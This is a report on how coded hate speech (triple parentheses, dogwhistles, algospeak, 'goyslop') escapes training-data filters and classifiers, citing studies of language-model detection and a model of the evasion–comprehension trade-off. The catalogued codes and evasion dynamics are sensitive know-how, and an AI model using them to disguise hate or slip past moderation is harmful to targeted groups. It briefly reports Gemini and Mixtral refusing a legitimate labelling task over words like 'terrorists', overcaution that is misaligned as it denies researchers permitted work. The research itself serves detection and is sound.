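# Changing Hate Codes and the Filters That Clean AI Training Data

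## Training-data filters and coded hateful content

Language models and image generators learn from text and images that developers collect mostly from the public web. To keep out some of the hateful material, developers use training-data filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents or images before training starts. Coded content is harder to filter because its hateful meaning is clear to an in-group but hidden from outsiders, automated systems, or both. A filter reflects the codes its makers had in mind when they built it, and the people who use these codes keep changing them.

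One well-documented code consists only of punctuation. In the mid-2010s, antisemites on Twitter and elsewhere put triple parentheses around the names of people they took to be Jewish, to single them out for harassment. On 6 June 2016 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, announced that it was adding this "echo" to its public database of hate symbols, and dated the symbol to a 2014 antisemitic podcast (ADL, 2016). The listing lag is the time between a code's first use and its entry in the list or classifier that a filter relies on. It was about two years for this database, and longer for any filter whose makers copied the entry later. The code was also hard to track in the meantime because most search engines strip out parentheses, according to RAC's *(((Echoes))) Send Anti-Semitic Reverberations Through the Internet*.

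Suppose a forum post from 2015 accuses a journalist of disloyalty, in correctly spelled and fairly polite English, and puts the journalist's name inside the triple parentheses. The post has to pass a series of steps before a model can learn from it.

### From web crawl to training data

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and *FLUX* (2026) describes their pipelines as largely alike in core design. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its pipeline in full, with document counts. The team started with 104 releases of the archive, up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents.

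Software first extracts the readable text from each page and discards the markup. Parentheses are ordinary characters, so the code comes through intact. The pipeline then discards pages whose web addresses are on a source blocklist. The Olmo list and the one in *CuraWeb* (2026) both cover spam and adult sites, categories that don't include political forums. The *CuraWeb* list reduced 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion.

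The Olmo pipeline then applies rules about form, dropping documents that are too short, too long or repetitive, or that contain too many symbols or too few letters. Six parentheses in a 200-word post will not trigger a rule against excessive symbols. A small classifier also removes documents that aren't in English. Together with the blocklist, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, brought the total down to 9.7 billion. If fifty sites had carried the post, deduplication would remove most of the copies but leave one.

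The last filter is a quality classifier, which scores each document by how closely it resembles text that the developer considers good. The Olmo team used question-and-answer and chat data as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. They combined the score with the document's topic to decide how often, if at all, to include the document in training, and about a third of the web documents in the pool reached the final mix. The classifier could well remove the post, since a forum quarrel seldom reads like a careful explanation. But it would be removing the post for its style, and it would keep the same accusation written in better prose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that standard pipelines similarly removed text planted to spoil training data because of its format.

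Developers vary the order of these steps, but the order doesn't change what happens to the post. None of the steps that *Olmo 3* lists for web pages targets hateful content. Some other pipelines include a harm filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for English and Chinese pages, crawled up to October 2025, that adds a classifier for sensitive content and scores every document for safety, among other things.

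### Four kinds of harm filter

Knowledge of hate codes enters the training-data pipeline through harm filters, and it is fixed at one point in time. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that filtering methods include word lists, source blocklists and trained classifiers. A fourth method is to instruct a large language model to judge each document.

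A word list contains only the strings of characters that people had added by its last edit. *From Data to Device* (2026) notes that the pipeline for C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl, includes an optional word-list filter. Our forum post contains no listed word, and a program that strips punctuation before it compares words would delete the code altogether. After June 2016, someone could add the parentheses to the list. That would still help with older posts because a training-data filter runs long after people wrote the text, unlike platform moderation, in which a site removes or restricts posts that appear on it. A list entry from 2016 can remove a post from 2015 if the developer runs the filter in 2017. The newest posts are the most likely to get through, because they may use codes that no list includes when the filter runs.

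But the new entry would also match harmless text, because a string match cannot distinguish hateful uses of triple parentheses from others. By the time of the announcement, some Jewish Twitter users had put the parentheses around their own names in solidarity, and triple parentheses are common in computer code.

Source blocklists contain addresses, not codes, so they still work when vocabulary changes. They remove a new slur on a listed site along with everything else on the site. But once a code spreads from an extremist forum to a mainstream one, the list can't remove it there, and a new forum stays in the data until someone lists it.

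A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it can recognise sentences that resemble those examples without matching them word for word. The date of its newest example and the labellers' understanding limit what it can recognise. If a labeller takes the triple parentheses for a typing quirk and marks the post as harmless, the classifier will learn to let such posts through.

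The large model used as a reader can draw on the most information, because its own training data may include a code and discussions of it. *Olmo 3* describes using this method for a different purpose. The team had Gemma 3, a Google model, check the first page of each academic PDF for sensitive personal information, had a smaller version classify the type of document, and used the answers to remove 4.9% of the files. A developer who used such a reader to filter hate would need to track when the reader's training data ends and when its instructions were last revised. The instructions are easy to change, and a developer can add a new code the day after someone reports it, but not one that is still unreported.

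Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over the same samples of Common Crawl and counted how many sentences naming people each one removed. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Another, drawn from a database of hate terms, removed about 0.5% for each group. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed just over 0.1%. The filters also differed in what they removed, so a developer's choice of filter determines which harms are overlooked.

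### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Every filter keeps some harmful content (a miss) and removes some harmless content (a false alarm). A classifier's balance between these errors depends on its decision threshold, the score above which it removes a document.

In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 1,000 are hateful, and a classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes 700 hateful documents and 5,000 harmless ones, missing 300 hateful documents. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 removes 900 hateful documents and 30,000 harmless ones. The filter then misses two thirds fewer hateful documents but removes six times as many harmless ones, and only about 3% of the documents it removes are hateful.

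Suppose the 100 remaining misses all use a code that came into use after the labelling, and the classifier scores them 0.01, the same as an ordinary page about gardening. To catch them, the developer would need a threshold so low that it would also remove most of the harmless documents. Lowering the threshold helps with documents that contain some signs of hate the classifier was trained to detect, but it does very little about a code missing from the training data.

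### OpenAI's image filters

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, a 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned images and filtered out two categories, graphic violence and sexual content. The filters did not target hate symbols, but their well-documented method shows how any such filter learns what to remove.

The developers first wrote a specification of each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each, and trained a first classifier. They then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people should label next. To reduce false alarms, they set the threshold so that the classifier flagged nearly all harmful images along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. This could not reveal harmful images that the classifier missed, so they also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different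 portions of the labelled data and noted which known harmful images these versions tended to misclassify. They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label those too.

OpenAI chose a conservative filter threshold for the final run, preferring to lose good images over keeping bad ones. It argued that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. It also affected women and men unevenly, making the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI partly corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

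For hate codes, this process would rely on the snapshot for both the specification and the first few hundred examples. The search for misses could extend coverage a little by finding redrawn or blurred variants of symbols in the starting set. But because it works outward from known positives, it would not reach a symbol that looks like none of them. Even if it did, the labellers would need to recognise the symbol.

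According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the developers extended the earlier filters and tried to remove the most explicit material, including "images of some hate symbols". They relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as hateful imagery. This gave them more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. The card's passage on data filtering does not list the symbols or give the date they were selected, so outsiders cannot tell which codes were too new to be included.

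### Current practice

The best-documented recent work on filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a large model to extract key terms from 24,453 relevant papers and documents. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, then used a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents to decide which flagged documents to remove. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining data. The filtered models kept their general abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge largely failed to do so.

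The two-stage design uses less than 1% as much computing power as training, because more than nine in ten documents never reach the classifier. This seems a reasonable trade-off for biology, since a text about pathogens can hardly avoid technical vocabulary. Coded hate is close to the worst case for this design, because a post that contains no listed term stays in the training data without reaching the classifier, however good the classifier is.

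The result may not carry over to coded hate for another reason. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering for toxicity has not given comparable protection in other experiments. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as abusive language. Coded hate involves both, since the meaning of a given symbol is a precise and fairly rare fact, while hostility towards a group appears in plain words all over the web.

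Moonshot, a Chinese developer, applied topic filtering to a leading model in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before it released the model for download. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the skill that the new training had added. Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, announced K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Post-training is the later training, on chosen examples and feedback, that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Since K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in its post-training, the cuts probably applied to that stage and left the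 original web data as it was.

Moonshot at least measured the effect, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called such a frank account unusual for a model launch. A developer making the same comparison for coded hate would need a test set of codes, which would go out of date just as the filter would.

Most developers disclose less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the outcome. Stranisci and Hardmeier likewise observe that many older open datasets came with their filters, while recent reports tend to describe filtering in a general sentence or two. For most models in wide use, then, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter includes the triple parentheses, let alone a more recent code.

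It remains unclear whether filters built from snapshots can keep up with changing codes, or whether some leakage, meaning coded content that enters training data unintentionally, is unavoidable. It is also unclear whether someone could exploit this gap on purpose. Ordinary filters do not rule out data poisoning, which is placing content in training data to change how a model behaves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 28.8% of the web pages carrying injected comments got past the rule-based filters.

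## How coded content stays readable to people and hidden from classifiers

People who use coded content risk disguising a message so lightly that a filter may recognise it, or so heavily that their own readers won't. The range of disguise that works between these extremes depends on the kind of code. Researchers have several overlapping names for the kinds, but we can distinguish them fairly well by whom the writer wants to reach and whom the writer wants to shut out.

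| Kind | Example | Whom the writer wants to reach | Whom the writer wants to shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwhistle | "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish" | A few insiders | Most other people |
| Algospeak | "seggs" for "sex" | As many people as possible | Automated moderation |
| Euphemism | "passed away" for "died" | Everyone | Nobody |
| In-group slang | "looksmaxx" for improving one's looks | Members of a group | Often nobody in particular, though outsiders get lost |

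A dogwhistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for a few. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works with the word "cosmopolitan". Most people take it to mean "worldly", but insiders infer the second meaning from the word combined with the sort of person they recognise the speaker to be. A speaker who faces criticism can insist on the literal meaning. Some dogwhistles don't change the message and only show insiders that the speaker is one of them.

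Algospeak is wording that people change so that automated moderation misses it but other people still understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines it using the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressees of a message and the bystanders who overhear it. In algospeak, the addressees are people and the bystander is a machine. Encryption normally does the reverse, hiding a message from people while machines can still process it.

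In-group slang mainly marks membership, but it can also hide meaning from outsiders. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the slang of two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They found that Incels users coin words mostly to show that they belong, while Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols that outsiders can't decipher.

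Codes built the same way can be of different kinds. A respelled word, for example, may be algospeak, slang or a joke. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded expressions into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, and deliberately leaves out why anyone wrote them.

### Cases that strain the definitions

"Soy" usually refers to a bean, but it can also mock a man as liberal and therefore weak and effeminate. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of a word with a second, coded sense. The same word can therefore be a dogwhistle in one sentence and harmless in the next. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that many of the terms they collected, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", have innocent meanings that may be more common than the coded ones.

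People also use a coded meaning to object to it. In 2001, a member of the US House of Representatives warned of fears in the Muslim world that America's campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. Kruk and colleagues class the speech as referential because it draws on the prejudice behind the coded sense of "terrorist" without endorsing it. Other speakers repeat a phrase without knowing its second meaning, and scholars disagree about whether that counts as a dogwhistle. It doesn't under the two questions above, since the speaker isn't trying to shut anyone out. But a training-data filter has only the text, so it often can't distinguish a speaker who doesn't know the second meaning from one who is careful to hide it.

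Many people who use algospeak mean no harm. TikTok creators have used it for posts about sex education, LGBTQ life and mental health because they expected moderation to restrict those posts unfairly. People who discuss their own abuse or illness may need it for the same reason. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* describes how censoring common mental health terms can make the coded substitutes normal, which leaves the platform with the same moderation problem as before.

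Posts about self-harm fit two of the definitions at once. In *Digital mental health and hidden support*, Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025) analysed 400 such posts on TikTok and found that indirect wording could help posts avoid moderation and help users recognise one another. None of the posts carried a platform warning, and 97.5% of the accounts were still active when the researchers collected the data. Some posts offered support or encouraged recovery, while others presented self-harm as normal. A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of harm would remove both kinds, along with the creators' sex education.

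### GPT-3 and the dogwhistle glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues did the first large computational study of dogwhistles. From academic papers, journalism and community wikis, they compiled a glossary of 340 English terms, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. Each entry has an explanation and at least one real example. They labelled 193 terms as formal, the sort a politician might use in a speech, and 147 as informal terms that began on the internet.

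They then tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Given 51 differently worded requests for examples of dogwhistles, it produced 153 of the glossary's 340 terms (45%), including 69.4% of the formal terms but only 12.9% of the informal ones. The glossary also includes symbols and emojis, but the only one GPT-3 produced was the well-publicised triple parentheses.

For the reverse task, the researchers gave GPT-3 a term and asked what it meant, using 12 prompts for each of 480 terms and variants. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt offered no help, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined "dogwhistle" and asked what the term "secretly" meant. GPT-3 evidently had information about many codes that it produced only when the prompt hinted at a hidden meaning. A filter prompt that asks only whether a page is harmful is probably closer to the prompt that offered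 no help.

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned these meanings from extremist posts in its training data, or from articles that exposed the codes. They couldn't determine which from their experiment. The second explanation would fit the weak results on informal terms, which fewer outsiders had written about. It would also be a problem for filters, because a model's ability to recognize a code would depend on how widely the code had been publicized.

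The researchers also tested Perspective, the toxicity classifier that removed so few sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison. They took 237 templates for hateful sentences, such as "___ are disgusting", from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. They filled the gap in each template with an ordinary name for a group, a slur for it or a dogwhistle. The 7,665 resulting sentences covered racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms. Perspective gave each sentence a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic.

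On average, sentences with dogwhistles scored lower than those with ordinary group names or slurs. This held for all three kinds of prejudice and for Perspective's scores for severe toxicity and identity attacks. The open hostility in the templates stayed the same, so only the name of the target made the difference. Sentences with slurs, especially antisemitic slurs, also scored lower on average than those with ordinary names. Perspective may not have identified the target in those sentences.

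Perspective's low scores were correct in one sense. It predicts how readers will react, and most readers wouldn't recognize an insult to "cosmopolitans" as an attack on Jews.

### Telling coded from plain uses

Kruk and colleagues compared newer models with people. They recruited 62 online workers to judge 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. The workers were right about whether a sentence contained a dogwhistle 66.8% of the time. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time and Google's Gemini 86.7%. Defining the dogwhistle was harder. The workers, who could choose from seven options, defined it correctly 47.3% of the time, and Gemini, the best of the models, did so 73.5% of the time.

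So the models did better than the outsiders whom dogwhistles are supposed to fool, but they were still too unreliable to find and explain dogwhistles unaided. The researchers then tried an easier task, giving each model a known dogwhistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the word, and asking which sentences used it in the coded sense. The test covered 13 terms and 124 sentences. To reduce errors, they repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. At best, 96.2% of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as coded really were, though the stricter rule also made it miss more coded sentences.

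The researchers then applied the method, with three repetitions, to a sample of more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congressional Record. Every passage contained a glossary term, so a simple word list would have flagged them all. GPT-4 consistently marked 16,550 as coded. The rest included plain uses and an unknown number of coded ones that it missed. The researchers checked 400 of the marked passages by hand and found that 85.3% were labeled correctly. The figure rose to 89.4% when they also accepted passages where the word was coded but had a different hidden meaning from the one in the glossary. In some Reddit posts, "terrorists" was a jibe at liberals. Most of the remaining errors were referential or unknowing uses.

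This method could greatly reduce false alarms in a training-data filter, because a model could check each match before the filter removed the page. It only works on codes that are already known. Gemini and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, sometimes blocked or declined the task because the sentences contained words such as "terrorists" or "groomers". A developer using such a model as a filter would have to decide what to do with the pages it refused to judge.

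### Tests of newer models

De Kock and colleagues asked whether models could handle slang that developed inside extremist forums. They collected 19.4 million posts from Incels and Stormfront, up to November 2024, and used software to pick out 3,050 words from each forum that its users seemed to favour. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then judged which words were in-group slang, accepting 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

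Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, was best at recognising the slang, with an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. (F1 falls both when a model misses terms and when it flags too many.) Part of the difference came from Incels users building new words from a few familiar pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the score for Incels dropped to 71.0%.

Llama 3.3 explained coded terms much better when it was given examples of their use. It defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly with only a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% with fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. For Stormfront, ten posts raised the figure to only 73.5%. The forum's acronyms may explain this. "KLASP" stands for a Ku Klux Klan motto, "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and posts that merely use the acronym don't reveal what it stands for. Examples can also mislead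 the model. One term was the name of a transphobic meme about a helicopter, but all ten posts it received were about actual helicopters.

De Kock and colleagues warn that removing toxic text before pretraining may leave models less able to understand extremist language, though they did not test this by training models with and without such text. If they are right, a model trained on cleaned data may be worse at filtering the training data for later models.

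The most recent test is broader and doesn't focus on hate. Firoozfar and colleagues had two people label 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. The labellers found at least one coded expression in 44.8% of the posts, so a program that always answered "no coded expression" would have been right 55.2% of the time. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 were right 78.5% to 82.2% of the time. Adding descriptions of the 11 classes to the prompt raised this to 82.8% to 84.3%. The models were much worse at pointing to the coded words. They found 48% to 62% of the expressions with the plain prompt and 59% to 66% with the descriptions, but adding the descriptions also tended to produce more false alarms.

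Detection rates depended on the type of code. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.5% of posts with altered spellings, but only 56.2% of posts that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. The class descriptions raised these figures to 94.0% and 71.1%, but barely narrowed the gap. Many dogwhistles belong to the harder class because they use normally spelled words, such as "cosmopolitan".

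Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two conventional classifiers on some of the posts and tested them on others found with different keywords. This is a reasonable simulation of applying a filter to a new code, and both classifiers were right only about 68% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the language. On 800 Chinese reviews of restaurants and other businesses, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 was right 58.3% of the time with the plain prompt, not far above guessing, and 70.0% with the class descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 71.9% to 80.7%. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) also reports uneven results for slightly older models on Chinese reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded language but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. Newer models are clearly better than GPT-3 but still miss a large share of coded expressions.

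### The trade-off between understanding and detection

All these tests take a code as given and ask how well a model copes with it. Fillies and colleagues ask how far a writer can go in disguising a message before the disguise defeats its purpose. They propose that understanding falls along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that drops slowly, then steeply, then slowly again:

$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}}$$

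Here $d$ is the amount of alteration, $U(d)$ is the share of readers who still understand, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the curve falls. At $d = \beta$, half of readers still understand, and beyond that point most do not. $D(d)$ is the probability that a detector flags the message, and it follows a curve of the same shape with its own steepness and midpoint. A writer who wants to reach people and avoid the detector would look for the $d$ that maximizes $U(d)\,(1 - D(d))$.

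To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o recognised them as false. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher altered each sentence at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of its words, starting with the most important word. Repeating this with seven strategies, including code words, emojis, paraphrases, abbreviations and altered spellings, produced 700 test items. Models then judged whether each item was misinformation, which measured detection, and tried to restore the original words, which served as a proxy for understanding.

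For GPT-4o-mini, half of the statements escaped detection after about 2.7 code words (3.7 in another table of the same paper), but the model's ability to restore the original words fell to one half after about 0.85. A single unfamiliar code word usually kept the model from recovering the original, while most of the statements still set off the detector. Putting the fitted curves for code words into the product above gives a maximum of about 3%, so a writer who used code words with strangers would gain almost nothing.

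By contrast, when the researchers swapped letters for similar-looking numbers or symbols, GPT-4o-mini could mostly restore the words, and it still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level. These substitutions follow conventions that are common on the web, so they hide little from a model trained on web text. Fillies and colleagues note, however, that some strategies disrupted detection while leaving the wording largely recoverable.

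Code words are useful only to a writer whose readers already know them. Fillies and colleagues explain this through common ground, the knowledge that people in a conversation share. Common ground moves the midpoint $\beta$ to the right. Suppose outsiders reach their midpoint at one code word, the detector at three and insiders at five, and all three curves have a steepness of 2. A message with three code words then has an even chance of escaping the detector. About 98% of insiders understand it but only about 2% of outsiders do, so it works very well inside a forum and is useless as public propaganda.

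Writers who want a wide audience therefore have to use disguises that strangers can see through, or teach readers a private code first. Teaching a code takes time and gives outsiders a chance to learn it. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes the same difficulty in harm reduction, which gives people practical advice for making risky behaviour less dangerous. Heavy disguise can obscure the advice or keep the people who need it from finding it.

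The experiment supports this reasoning only in part. It did not test human readers, and a model that fails to restore a word to within 95% similarity may still understand the gist, as a person might. The alterations also began with the words GPT-4o had relied on most, which probably made evasion look easier than it would be for a writer who had to guess which words mattered. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer ones did no better against code words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both let half of the statements through after about 1.7 code words.

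The largest uncertainty is whether the numbers apply to hate. Detecting a false medical claim requires identifying what it says, so hiding one key noun may be enough to defeat a detector. Hateful posts often contain contempt or threats that remain visible when the target's name is hidden, which should make them easier to catch. But the polite accusation with triple parentheses shows neither openly, and the test included nothing like it.

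Common ground can also help the detector. When given ten posts and fuller instructions, Llama 3.3 could define nine in ten of the terms from an Incels forum, though someone first had to notice each term and collect the posts.

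## How codes change, and in what sense the change is adversarial

The tests above used fixed sets of codes, but people keep changing their codes. Three kinds of change affect filters in different ways.

People may invent a new form for an old meaning. In 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, including #anorexia, and users began to misspell them. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, traced how the misspellings multiplied over the next two years. The posts were still about the same things.

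People may also give an old form a new meaning. ADL's *Coded Hate* describes a case from late 2023, when the far-right Polish lawmaker Grzegorz Braun used a fire extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in the parliament building in Warsaw. Almost immediately, extremists adopted the fire extinguisher emoji as a symbol of "fighting back" against Jews, while everyone else kept using it in its ordinary sense.

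A code can also spread from a fringe forum to mainstream sites. "Goyslop" joins "goy", the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, to "slop". It originated on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and draws on a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed other people unhealthy food to weaken them. In *Lexical laundering*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Benzoni (2026) found the word almost only on forums until the end of 2023. Its use surged from late 2025, mostly on X, and health and wellness creators now apply it to processed food in general.

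The triple parentheses changed in more than one of these ways. Tuters and Hagen's *US AND (((THEM)))* traces them to an echo sound effect that the 2014 podcast played after Jewish-sounding surnames. In July 2017 a commenter on a far-right Facebook page put the parentheses around an insult instead of a name.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in meaning

Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, define it with two variables: $x$, the text that arrives, and $y$, the label it should receive, such as "hateful" or "harmless". Drift has occurred between two dates if the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ differs between them. That distribution has two parts:

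$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common each text is, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that label $y$ is correct for text $x$. "Virtual" drift changes only $p(x)$, while "real" drift changes $p(y \mid x)$, so the correct label for the same text changes.

A misspelled hashtag mostly changes $p(x)$. The string is new, but anyone who can read it would label the post as before. The fire extinguisher emoji changed $p(y \mid x)$, because a post that paired it with a menorah meant something different in 2024 than it would have in 2022. When a code spreads, $p(x)$ changes first, because the word appears on new sites and next to new topics. Then $p(y \mid x)$ changes too, because many of the new users don't know about the conspiracy theory.

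New forms mainly get past word lists. A classifier can still use the rest of the sentence and may recognise pieces of the altered word.

A new meaning for an ordinary word is harder for the classifier to catch. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 posts a year, of which 10 are hateful. A post with the word then has a 1% chance of being hateful, and a classifier trained on these posts will learn to treat the word as a sign of harmless text. Then a political event leads to another 290 hateful posts a year that use the word. The chance rises to 300 in 1,290, or 23%, but the classifier still behaves as though it were 1%. A word list does no better, because adding the word would remove 990 harmless posts a year to catch 300 hateful ones. This may explain why GPT-5.4 did worse on new meanings than on altered spellings in the test by Firoozfar and colleagues.

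How much a code's meaning changes for a filter depends on how much text the filter reads at once. An emoji used as a code is ambiguous on its own, but the replies below it may make its meaning clear. A filter that scores a whole page with its comments therefore has a better chance of detecting the code than one that scores single sentences.

### What moderation does to codes

The clearest evidence that moderation changes codes comes from research on posts about eating disorders. In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues published a study of 6.5 million public Instagram posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They found 17 popular hashtags that Instagram had banned or placed behind a warning, and 672 altered spellings of them. Stewart and colleagues later analysed the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of these 689 tags. About 51% had an altered tag and none of the originals,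 so a word list of the 17 restricted tags would have missed about half the posts.

The missed half was probably more worrying. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of Chancellor's study, reports that posts with altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community did.

Stewart and colleagues measured how far each tag had moved from its original by counting the letters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to produce it. "Anarexia" is one edit away from "anorexia" and "anarexyia" is two. Altered tags became more common over time, and the growth was greatest for tags three or four edits away.

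To see whether the restrictions had caused this, the researchers compared the Instagram posts with 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that used the same tags, which Twitter had not restricted. Only 15.0% of the tweets contained an altered tag, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After the restrictions, the average share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter.

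This is good evidence of an effect, but the effect may be smaller than the gap between the two sites. The gap is 37 points and the rise on Instagram was only 13, so Instagram users were probably already using more altered tags before the restrictions. Some of the "variants" also look like ordinary wording. One of the most common, "eatingdisorders", is just a plural. The evidence of evasion is much stronger for heavily altered tags. About one in ten of the Instagram posts contained a tag four edits from its original, while only 23 of the 4,043 tweets contained a tag more than one edit away.

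Recent studies of hate include no comparison of this quality. Most describe codes in use after moderation has had its effect. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, 2025) examines the comments under one TikTok video, the Daily Mail's clip of Elon Musk's speech at the January 2025 presidential inauguration. The video had 131,000 comments by 26 January. The researchers sorted comments by hand into four groups. One group, coded extremist language, included the number 88 for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet), respelled Nazi slogans and coloured squares arranged as Nazi-era flags. Some users explained to others how to use the codes.

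Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe conclude that these users wanted to avoid having their comments taken down. That is plausible for the respelled slogans, but they don't count the coded comments or compare them with comments on an unmoderated site. Some accounts under the same video also made little effort to disguise their views, using swastikas or pictures of Hitler as profile images.

*Hate in Small Portions* (2026), a study by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 German and English TikTok posts. The posts were published between January 2025 and February 2026, and each had more than 500 views. Brodersen and Fielitz labelled a weighted random sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% were ambiguous, with number codes, plays on sound or allusions that could, but need not, be read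 as antisemitic.

The ambiguous posts also had more views at the upper end. A post needed more than 27,000 views to be in the most-viewed quarter of ambiguous posts, compared with around 16,500 for explicit posts. Brodersen and Fielitz stress that their sample is not representative and that searching by hashtag finds only posts that people chose to tag. TikTok may also have removed many explicit posts before the researchers could collect them, which would make the explicit share of the sample smaller than the share originally posted. For a training-data filter, though, only the remaining posts matter, because a crawler can only copy what is still online.

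### Which codes leave the forums

Benzoni's study covers more sites: the team searched more than 15 platforms with about 1,000 keywords between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30% to 50% of keyword matches were relevant, so the team used a language model to classify each post, and about 305,000 were classified as antisemitic. At least a quarter of these came from 4chan. Benzoni estimates that the true share is nearer 60%, because the team kept only a fifth of the 4chan posts it collected.

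He follows four expressions that spread to different degrees. Compound slurs built on a homophobic suffix hardly spread at all, and nearly three quarters of their uses were still on 4chan. "Gorillion", which mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, was used on forums at a steady rate for years. Its use on X rose sharply in October 2023 with the war in Gaza, while its use on 4chan stayed flat. "Goyslop" spread further and acquired a meaning that people can use without knowing the original. The suffix "-maxxing" spread furthest. It came from incel forums and became general slang for improving something, and extremists now attach it to antisemitic words again.

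According to Benzoni, a word spreads if it looks innocent enough for outsiders to pick up. Nobody has to plan this. Forum users coin many words, most of which die out, and few people elsewhere adopt the openly hateful ones. The words that reach mainstream sites are therefore disproportionately those that are hardest for people and filters to recognise.

He also argues that classifiers that compare meanings rather than exact words will miss such terms, because a word like "goyslop" appears in sentences that resemble ordinary complaints about food. The article reports no test of this. Its keyword search is also limited to tracking codes that the researchers already know.

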